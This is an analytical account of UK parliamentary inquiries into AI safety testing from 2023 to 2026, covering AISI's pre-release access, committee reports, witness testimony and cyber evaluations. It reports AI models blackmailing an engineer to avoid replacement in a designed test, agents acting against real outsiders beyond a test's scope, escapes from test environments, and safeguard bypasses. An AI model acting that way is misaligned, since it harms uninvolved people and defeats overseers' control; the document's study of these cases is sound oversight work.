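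The evidence again came from experts. In a paper for the May 2024 Seoul summit, an international group of scientists had written that researchers "currently cannot" explain how general-purpose models reach their outputs in terms people can understand. The committee also quoted the Lords report on how poorly people understood language models. This evidence strongly supported the claim that models were unexplainable in 2024. The committee gave no separate evidence for the claim that some would remain so, which was a prediction about future research.

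The recommendation was practical because regulators could not wait for a complete theory of neural networks before checking a medical product. It was also consistent with what the Birmingham researchers and doctors had told the committee about proven treatments.

But an output test can mislead if the test cases share a flaw. The breast cancer algorithm that MPs heard about early in the inquiry would have scored very well on any scans with the diagnosis printed in the corner. Testers would have had to remove the printed text to discover the problem, and they might not have thought to do that without first looking at how the algorithm worked.

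Michael Cohen had raised a more serious objection in January 2023, that a sufficiently clever system might give good outputs in every test until people could no longer switch it off. The committee did not mention this objection in its interim report or when it later recommended output tests.

The new approach also made access more important. Testers who cannot look inside a model must judge it by its behaviour, and they can observe that before release only if the developer lets them use the model. The committee discussed the approach and access in separate chapters and did not connect them.

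### Existential risk as a matter for the security services

On existential risk, the last of its twelve challenges, the committee took a clearer position than in 2023. It wrote that the government's original assessment of the risk, "high impact but low probability", appeared to be accurate. It said that regulators should concentrate on present harms, and that the national security services should take the lead in assessing existential risk, with help from AISI.

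The committee offered very little support for the low probability. It cited a government paper describing two ways people might lose control of AI, either by gradually handing over important decisions or because AI systems actively seek influence. It then quoted the Seoul paper, which said there was "no consensus among experts" about how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might happen. It also mentioned that paper's warning that AI agents could tend to seek power, because resources and freedom from oversight would help them achieve their goals. Neither paper estimated the probability as low.

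AISI's new results would have supported the committee's view of the near future, because agents that could not complete complex tasks were unlikely to take over the world that year. The results would not have supported its view of later models. The committee agreed with the government about the probability without citing the best available test evidence for its conclusion.

The security services it chose understood hostile states and terrorists, and could handle information too dangerous to publish. But Mian had already told the committee that there were "clear limitations" on how much AISI could disclose about national security tests (Q669), so Parliament might see less of the evidence on the gravest risks than on everyday ones.

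The committee also said that if existential risk became more acute, governments should discuss it at international meetings such as the AI safety summits. Governments would need early evidence to notice such a change before a dangerous model was in use. AISI planned to look for some of this evidence by testing whether systems could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI. If companies withheld their newest models, AISI would have to wait until release to test them or rely on what the companies chose to tell it.

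### The government's reply in January 2025

Labour won the July 2024 election, and Chi Onwurah became chair of the new science committee. The government's response to the old committee's report appeared on 10 January 2025, according to UK Parliament, more than seven months after the report.

By then, the companies had become more cooperative, and two of those that Politico had named were letting AISI test at least some models before release. In June 2024, Anthropic said that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In November, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of that model, and in December they published another on OpenAI's o1. These tests showed that voluntary access could work, but not whether Politico had been right in April or what would happen if a company refused.

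Ministers did not give the committee the full list it had asked for. Whittaker wrote in *Governance of AI*, a summary of the response for a law firm, that AISI was working with several developers but that the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Wiggin, another law firm, reported in its own summary, also titled *Governance of AI*, that AISI was still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after deployment.

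Companies have legitimate secrets, including the release dates and abilities of unfinished products, but these do not justify withholding everything. Once a model is on sale, the fact that AISI tested it first is unlikely to help a competitor much, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both allowed AISI to publish results. Naming a company that had refused access might embarrass it without revealing anything about its technology. Ministers may have feared that doing so would make future cooperation harder, which is a reasonable concern for a body that depends on goodwill, but also a disadvantage of depending on it.

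Ministers continued to withhold this information. In October 2025, Narayan (2025) told an MP in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested over 30 models since its creation, through voluntary collaboration. In another written question, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. The total indicated that AISI had done a lot of testing, but not how many models it had tested before release or which ones it had missed. The same uncertainty arose again later in 2026, when companies reportedly withheld new models.

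The committee had said only that ministers should be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved insufficient. The government's response went further, promising to consult shortly on "highly targeted" laws that would place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems. Labour had already made that promise in its manifesto, and the response did not cite any failed test or proven refusal of access to justify it. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, wrongly said the government agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was required.

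The government also repeated its promise to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to Wiggin, the purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. A law could establish AISI without giving it the right to test models. The important question for the committee was whether the binding requirements would include a duty to hand over models before release, and the government left that to the consultation.

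Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. On 3 February, a written ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) repeated the promise and said the law would build on the voluntary commitments that companies had made in Seoul. The government had still not introduced a bill by October 2026, and its emphasis had changed. When asked about compulsory safety assessments in April 2026, Narayan said the government favoured regulating nearly all AI "at the point of use" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

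On 29 January 2025, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, sent Onwurah the first full International AI Safety Report. In his letter, Kyle (2025) described it as the work of 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support such a report. The UK had commissioned it as the summit's host, and AISI hosted the team that supported the writers. The report reviewed the scientific evidence but made no policy recommendations.

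The new committee therefore had a much better guide to the science than its predecessor had when it began work in 2022. The experts warned that existing evaluations relied mainly on spot checks, which could miss dangers or misjudge a model's abilities because test conditions differ from real use. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared if a danger appears suddenly. Kyle told Onwurah that the report would be an important resource for policymakers. He did not mention the promised legislation or say which unreleased models AISI had been able to test.

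## The human rights committee's inquiry into AI, July 2025 to September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its AI inquiry in July 2025, six months after ministers promised the science committee a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models. It wanted to find out whether existing law gave people in the UK enough protection. Other committees were already studying parts of the subject, but the human rights committee thought its remit, which covers every government department, suited a technology with so many uses. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham.

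The inquiry had a particular focus on privacy and discrimination, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, so frontier models were not an obvious subject for it. Early witnesses included the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International. But Lord Alton, the crossbench peer who chaired the hearings, wrote in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) that he had quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threat from AI to put the inquiry in context. In December he invited two American academics to help members "gaze into the future".

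### Yampolskiy and Mollick on control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school, appeared together on 17 December 2025. Early in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), they were asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves. Both said no, but for different reasons. Mollick said that the companies want to grow, and that even well-meaning ones cannot foresee what a general-purpose technology will do. He gave the example of ChatGPT, whose makers had not expected it to disrupt education.

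Yampolskiy thought the problem was worse, because even a trustworthy company could not control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. As evidence, he said that no company had published a paper, a patent or "even a rigorous blog post" explaining how it would control one, and that tests had already shown existing models lying, trying to escape and resorting to blackmail. He said the companies would typically attach a report about such problems to a model and release it anyway.

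His first point, the absence of evidence, does not prove that control is impossible, but it is reasonable to expect the people building a dangerous system to explain how they will keep it safe. Several companies had published research plans by then, but none had a method known to work on a superintelligence.

The second point was about test results, which Michael Cohen had not offered MPs when he made a similar case in January 2023. Yampolskiy did not name a model or a test, and no member asked which tests he meant. He may have meant those in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Anthropic had given the model a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model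 could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The result showed that a model might choose blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Lord Murray, a Conservative, asked the witnesses for ten-year forecasts and asked how certain they were. Yampolskiy cited forecasts of roughly human-level AI between 2027 and 2030 from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He thought a 90 per cent chance of this was reasonable, and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. He added that companies might take much longer to put such systems to use, and gave the example of video calls, which engineers invented decades before most people used them.

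Mollick's evidence made any such forecast look less reliable. He said that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI insiders at 8 per cent. Two companies' systems reached gold standard in 2025. This was only one prediction, but the experts had underestimated the pace of progress, so it gave members no reason to dismiss Yampolskiy's dates as too early.

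Yampolskiy's explanation of why a superintelligence would be dangerous was less developed than his forecast. He compared the gap between it and people to the gap between people and squirrels, and said nobody could anticipate what it might do. That explains why people might be unable to stop it, but not why it would harm them. Cohen had tried to explain this by arguing that a system would seize control of its own reward, but nobody asked Yampolskiy for an explanation.

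Murray asked how to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Yampolskiy suggested national bans, appealing to company leaders' interest in staying alive, and favouring narrow tools, such as those that predict protein shapes. He said regulators could tell narrow projects from general ones by their training data, because a general system needs very varied data. But ordinary chatbots already used very varied data, so this test would not pick out the dangerous systems. Yampolskiy accepted that his measures would at best delay the problem.

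Sir Desmond Swayne, another Conservative, raised the right to life. He had just received a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and asked how worried the witnesses were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and, when Swayne asked whether to build a bunker, replied that it would not help.

Mollick put himself at four or five. He was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, but had no way of measuring the chance of a disaster, and told members not to let his five discourage them from listening to "the 11s". His research had found AI surprisingly good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and he expected this unevenness to last for some time. He thought companies would spend ten years adapting to the systems they already had, even if progress stopped that day.

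Mollick also described the session's only detailed test result, from an OpenAI study called GDPval. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote typical tasks from their jobs, which took other experts four to eight hours or more. A third group then compared the experts' work with an AI's without knowing which was which. Mollick said the graders had preferred the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 about 48 per cent of the time and a newer OpenAI model's over 70 per cent, but OpenAI's figures counted ties as well as wins. The Claude result is more believable because it came from OpenAI's own study and put a rival top. The study supported Mollick's claim that AI was changing work quickly, but had no bearing on whether anyone could control AI.

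The two men's advice to the government followed from these different concerns. Mollick wanted a body that followed the newest models closely, spotted harms as they appeared and made rules quickly. Yampolskiy wanted to ban the development of uncontrolled general superintelligence. Mollick's approach works only if society survives the first serious harm and can learn from it, which Yampolskiy doubted. Mollick called existential risk a different conversation, and members did not ask him how a fast regulator would deal with it.

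### Building safety in

On 14 January 2026 the committee asked three more witnesses for solutions. One was Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who had also led the International AI Safety Report. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Serban described LawZero's plan for a "scientist AI", which would try to understand the world but have no goals of its own beyond its instructions. Cohen had told MPs that a system that only makes predictions would have no reason to take over. LawZero was trying something similar but was only starting, and Serban had no results to report.

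He thought existing safeguards were fragile because nobody can list every conversation a model might have. A developer that finds its model explaining how to build a bomb adds a rule against answering. Users then ask for a film scene in which a character builds one, and the developer adds another rule. He compared this to patching an infinite leaking roof with duct tape.

Serban wanted the law to require independent audits. He said auditors should see the training data and how engineers had built the model, because questioning it from outside was not enough. He argued that companies could not audit themselves, and told members about an engineer at a leading developer whose boss had ordered him to release a model that was failing its tests. He did not name the company, the model or the tests, so members could not check the story. When Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer and barrister, asked whether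 enough qualified auditors existed, he said there were enough to start with the large companies.

James Drayson, who ran the British start-up Locai Labs, described testing as "the Wild West", with each company choosing its own tests. His company had retrained a Chinese open model to reduce its political censorship. Murray asked how well this had worked, and Drayson said censorship had fallen from 50 to 10 per cent on Locai's own benchmark. Locai had written both the new training material and the test, so the model may have scored well because the test resembled its training material. Drayson did not say how many questions the test contained.

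Kay Firth-Butterfield, a consultant on responsible AI, told members that most of these models had "up to 60%" hallucinations, or made-up answers, and that the problem was not shrinking. She gave no source for the figure. It means little without knowing how the models were tested, because a model may make up far more when asked about obscure facts than when summarising a document it has been given.

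The witnesses were most persuasive about harms that had already happened. That month people had been using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of others. Kennedy also raised the case of a Midlands police chief who faced calls for his dismissal after relying on information about a football match that never took place.

Earlier in the hearing, Kennedy had asked whether developers of the large general models should have specific legal duties to avoid risks to human rights. All three witnesses agreed that they should. They also had something to gain, since LawZero was building a safety filter for other companies' models, Drayson sold a competitor to ChatGPT, and Firth-Butterfield advised companies on using AI responsibly. But the rules Drayson was asking for would also apply to his own company.

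### The minister on AISI and the promised law

At the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before its release. He mentioned data protection law's conditions on automated decisions, but said most regulators checked compliance after release (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026, Q100). She later reminded him that three regulators had told the committee they could not approve or reject a new AI product (Q110).

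Both times, Narayan pointed to AISI, which assessed models before release and helped developers reduce the risks. This was better than having no public testers, but AISI could not refuse to approve a model, as a medicines regulator can with a drug, or require developers to give it access to one.

Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, joined the hearing as a guest and asked its only question about an AISI test result. She pointed out that AISI, in its December 2025 report, had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, and asked Narayan, the minister, whether he was confident that Britain could cope (Q104). Narayan said he would never be complacent enough to feel "deeply confident", but took some assurance from AISI's expertise. Neither of them mentioned the report's finding that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months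 earlier, which showed that safeguards could improve a great deal and still fail.

She also asked about putting AISI on a statutory footing, which the government had promised the old science committee a year earlier. Narayan said AISI's access to unreleased models was the best in the world and he saw no reason to change AISI's design to improve that access, though he would keep the question under review. In a Lords debate the month before, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government had likewise called close collaboration with companies "the best way to proceed".

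He did not say how many models AISI had seen or missed before release, so members could not judge the claim about access. Even if AISI did have good access that February, companies could later stop granting it, and in September American developers withheld new models for 17 days.

Narayan was also pleased that international discussion had moved away from long-term risk. He called the Bletchley summit an "insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, and contrasted it with the summit he had just attended in India, where 250,000 people had discussed issues such as child safety (Q102). Attendance is some evidence of what the public cares about, but not of how likely a catastrophe is. Lord Rook, who had asked about international cooperation, did not challenge the comparison.

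Members pressed Narayan harder on present harms. Onwurah asked whether anyone had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that her predecessors had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen one review covering all of AI, and kept returning to a gap the government had found in how online safety law covers chatbots (Q103). Murray asked about a welfare department algorithm that had produced discriminatory results when looking for benefit fraud (Q107). The department's own analysis, which campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law, had found differences between groups of claimants. This was test evidence about a system in use, but Narayan could not remember whether the system counted as AI.

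### What the report covers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026. Most of it covers harms that people were already experiencing. The sections on testing by regulators before release and on AISI take up about three of the main text's 72 pages. Equality, privacy and the right to a remedy take up about seven pages in the chapter on risks alone, and the committee returns to them when it examines the law. No heading refers to catastrophic or existential risk.

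The summary's examples are fake sexual images of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places. The committee could learn about these from affected people, campaigners and lawyers without testing a frontier model.

The committee still had less test evidence than it might have wanted. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing and criminal justice, told it that nobody had published an evaluation comparing live facial recognition with less intrusive police methods. The National Physical Laboratory's study had shown how often the software misidentifies people of different races, but not whether the police needed the software.

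### A law, a regulator and duties on developers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main proposal was an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems and prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. In its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee argued that existing laws apply mainly when someone puts a system to use, that regulators cannot test or stop it beforehand, and that AISI has no statutory power.

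These are facts about the law, which anyone can check, and the minister had accepted the main one in February. They are stronger evidence than any forecast the committee heard. They do not settle whether prior approval would do more good than harm, since a slow process could delay a useful medical tool as well as a harmful one. The committee tried to limit such delays with lighter rules for low-risk uses such as shopping.

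It also wanted a single independent regulator that could set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish companies. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI and none was dedicated to it, so someone harmed by an AI system might not know which to approach. But the regulators who gave evidence said they needed more money and closer cooperation, and a new body would compete with them for the same few experts. Drayson preferred expert regulators in each sector, though he also wanted an independent body with access to training data. The claim that one central body would work better was expert opinion.

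The argument for placing duties on developers was that whoever can best prevent a harm should be responsible for preventing it. A small business that buys a chatbot cannot inspect its training data or retrain it. The January witnesses supported this argument, and the Grok case illustrated it. One objection was that a developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general model, as John McDermid had already pointed out in evidence to peers. The committee partly met this objection by varying the duties according to each company's role and the seriousness of the risk. The argument did not depend on frontier testing, though developers would have to run tests to fulfil the duties.

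### What became of the testimony on loss of control

The committee included Yampolskiy's warning and recommended something close to the ban he had asked for. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the bill would prohibit the development and supply of very powerful systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", that risk widespread and very serious harm, including through an ability to evade human control. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

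Yet the committee left this proposal, its most far-reaching recommendation, out of both its summary and its press notice, which mention bans only on dangerous uses. Even a minister who read the summary carefully could easily miss it. In the 2024 Lords report, by contrast, the summary was more dramatic than the chapter.

Yampolskiy was probably not the only influence. In January, a speaker in a Lords debate had quoted the head of MI5 on future AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two days before the committee agreed its text, New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) reported a warning from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, that AI that escapes its testing environment is too powerful. Agents had escaped their testing environments over the summer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who was the committee's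 chair by September, was also sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill was part of a wider campaign described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

A human rights committee had good reason to consider such a danger, because the right to life can require a government to act before anyone dies. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that had killed 39 people, partly because the authorities had not done enough after experts warned them of the hazard about two years earlier. Those experts had inspected the tip, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist, so the case supports taking early warnings seriously more clearly than it supports a particular ban.

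The ban also left open how it would be enforced. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* points out that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses, but none of its prohibitions limits a system's capabilities. Enforcing such a limit requires measuring those capabilities, and a ban on development requires doing so before the system is finished, perhaps by testing weaker models for early signs that they can avoid human control. That would require agreed warning indicators, which the Lords committee had requested in 2024, and a right to test models inside companies.

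The committee reasonably spent most of its report on present harms, for which it could point to victims, documented cases and clear gaps in the law. It was also reasonable to include loss of control, but a recommendation to prohibit a whole class of technology needed more support and should have appeared in the summary. The oral evidence for a ban, heard in December, consisted of expert opinion, prediction markets and unnamed tests, and members had not examined any of it closely.

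The government rejected the idea almost at once. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that the deadline for a formal response to the committee passed in mid-November without any commitments. Within days the business committee published its own proposals for a regulator.

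## Test results and incidents brought to MPs, April to early October 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after the human rights committee questioned the AI minister, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. AISI had tested the model before its release and published the results that month, so MPs did not have to rely on the company's own claims.

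### A simulated attack on a company network

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In one, a "capture the flag" challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

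Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation. To test whether a model could combine the skills, AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16.

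With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. By December AISI had built a range with stronger security, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

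### "They cry wolf all the time"

On 14 April the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, heard the first witnesses in an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Dame Wendy Hall said of the AI companies that "they cry wolf all the time" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, transcript, 2026, Q3). She recalled that in February 2019 OpenAI had called an early GPT model too dangerous to release, and said Anthropic was now doing the same with Mythos. She accepted that the companies were partly being careful, but thought they were also using hype to make customers feel they had to buy.

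Hall did not mention AISI's test results, and no member asked about them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, as Hall said, but AISI did not sell the model, so its results were the obvious way to check the company's claims.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes another argument from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI's figures are consistent with the benchmark comparison, since GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. But the lack of a catastrophe may be due more to the model's safeguards, or to who had tried to misuse it so far, than to limits on what it could do.

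Hall thought AISI was the best institute of its kind in the world (Q6). She also said companies could release whatever they liked, which was like "running an experiment that we cannot undo". When the Conservative MP Alison Griffiths asked how to decide which models could be released, Hall said nobody knew yet. She believed there was time to develop the measurements because AI was advancing more slowly than the companies claimed (Q8). She gave no figures for the speed of progress, but AISI published some the following month.

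### How AISI measures progress

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The tasks are self-contained hacking problems, and each one's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and uses the success rates to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it would complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, which refers to the expert's time, not the model's.

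In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, its estimate had been eight months. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so the difference soon becomes large:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 16-minute horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
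| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 84 minutes | 7.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |

These are only illustrations, because AISI fitted its curve to past results and warned against using it to predict. The estimate seems fairly reliable as a description of the past. With any one model left out, the doubling time was still between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that uses a similar method for software tasks in general, implied 4.2 months.

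The tasks behind the published time horizons cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it could compare models fairly. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and models were still improving at that limit. The time horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

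By May the tests were also becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI could tell that both models were well above the earlier trend, but not how far above. Hall may have been right that there was time to develop better measurements, but this one was already inadequate for these two models.

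AISI had meanwhile tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. That was twice the earlier version's success rate, but an improvement at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. A clearer sign of progress was that the new version finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI noted that testing later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates. A test of an early version may therefore not reflect the abilities of the version the public eventually gets.

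### What the minister told MPs in July

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence to the same inquiry on 8 July, shortly before Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. The Business and Trade Committee's July transcript, also titled *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), contains an early sign of the later dispute. The chair, Liam Byrne, mentioned that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks" (Q198). He was asking how Britain could depend less on American technology, and Narayan replied at length about computer chips without addressing the delay.

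Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, then asked about AISI's lack of legal power to test models before release. He overstated the problem by saying that AISI was therefore not testing any of them (Q216). Narayan replied that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He knew of no country, except possibly the United States, that had such access by law. He said AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" that these companies had released recently (Q217).

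Maynard's next question was more specific than almost anything a committee member had asked about testing since 2022. He said AISI had been unable to check that the final configuration of GPT-5.5 was effective, and that its results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim because it had little time (Q218). Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, said its results were in the companies' safety cards, and offered to send the committee more detail. This mostly addressed whether the tests had taken place, but Maynard had asked how thorough they were, and a safety card can include results even if the testers ran out of time.

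Narayan argued against changing the system because it worked. He described Britain's access as "very tenuous" and said it came from AISI's expertise rather than from a law, so anyone proposing a change should have to show that it would work better. His warning is sensible because companies that help willingly may share more than a law could make them share. But tenuous access might also fail when the government needed it, and ministers would then have no other way to get it.

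Maynard also quoted a government paper, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which said that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" (Q219). Narayan called this a "pretty low-probability scenario" but said he took it seriously because the impact would be so high. The Conservative government had said much the same in its 2023 white paper. Like his predecessors, Narayan did not say how anyone had estimated the probability, and Maynard did not ask him to explain it.

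Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop the release of a dangerous model. Narayan agreed, and said it could not stop capable Chinese models that anyone could download either, so the country should concentrate on becoming more resilient (Q221). The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this pattern holds, blocking a closed model would delay the spread of its abilities by only about half a year. Early testing of closed models also becomes more valuable, because defenders would get a few months' warning of what anyone will soon be able to download.

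### The summer's incidents

That summer, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had done things during tests that their operators had not intended. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic reported its own incidents, and AISI disclosed one on 4 August. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, thought the incidents suggested that such events could become common.

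According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. Staff had been running a cyber test that involved 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the test, including users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, informed GitHub and others affected, and planned to have METR review the incident independently.

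AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it often did to see the most a model could do. The agents had not escaped from a sealed environment.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which this behaviour occurred, out of 43 that it took part in (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35. The other five models did not behave this way in any of their combined 44 runs. These figures do not measure how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used things that an earlier one had left behind.

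AISI's own mistakes contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond what the testers intended. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

### What an incident shows that a test does not

Testers design planned tests to answer questions they have already thought of. AISI had set out to measure hacking skill. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it had not been clear that they needed to be told. The incident revealed behaviour that the testers had not expected and a weakness in their own precautions. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so they discovered the problem through general security monitoring.

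Incidents, though, have drawbacks as evidence, which a good test avoids. When a company reports that an agent misbehaved once, readers usually cannot tell whether that was once in ten runs or once in ten million. They also learn only of incidents the company noticed and chose to disclose, so a careful company may look worse than a careless one. AISI's incident is more informative than most because it happened during an evaluation and AISI published the number of runs.

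Even so, AISI could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A planned test could help with both. Testers could repeat the task in a sealed copy of the internet, with and without a clear rule against contacting outsiders, and with correct and faulty instructions. If the behaviour stopped whenever the rule was included, better instructions might be enough, but if it continued, the problem would lie deeper in the model. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), its own study of how the models' failure to respect their limits had contributed.

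Like the dog in the story Michael Osborne told MPs in January 2023, AISI's agents pursued the goal they had been given in a way nobody wanted. This supports the first half of the Oxford researchers' argument. The incidents give much less support to the second half, Michael Cohen's prediction that a clever system would behave well until nobody could switch it off. The agents misbehaved openly enough for staff to catch them and shut them down, and AISI thought they were simply trying to complete the task.

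### The letter and the statement

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked what the government had discussed with developers about containing their systems, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal requirements. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish the reply.

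The letter also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had told the committee in 2023 that companies could walk away from the Bletchley agreement, had taken what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Onwurah asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA.

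Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to Parliament about AI capabilities and the summer's incidents. He began with AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could "reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024, and added that the most recent models were well above this trend. This was a fair summary, although he had rounded 4.7 months to five and "reliably" meant an 80% success rate. He did not mention the limit on tokens or the lack of long tasks, both of which suggest that the models were more capable than the figure implied. The estimate was seven months old. If the trend had merely continued, the time horizon would have been about 2.6 times as long as it was in February.

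Narayan, the minister, used the test result to show that capabilities were rising quickly and the incidents to show that controls were not keeping up. Neither would have supported both points alone.

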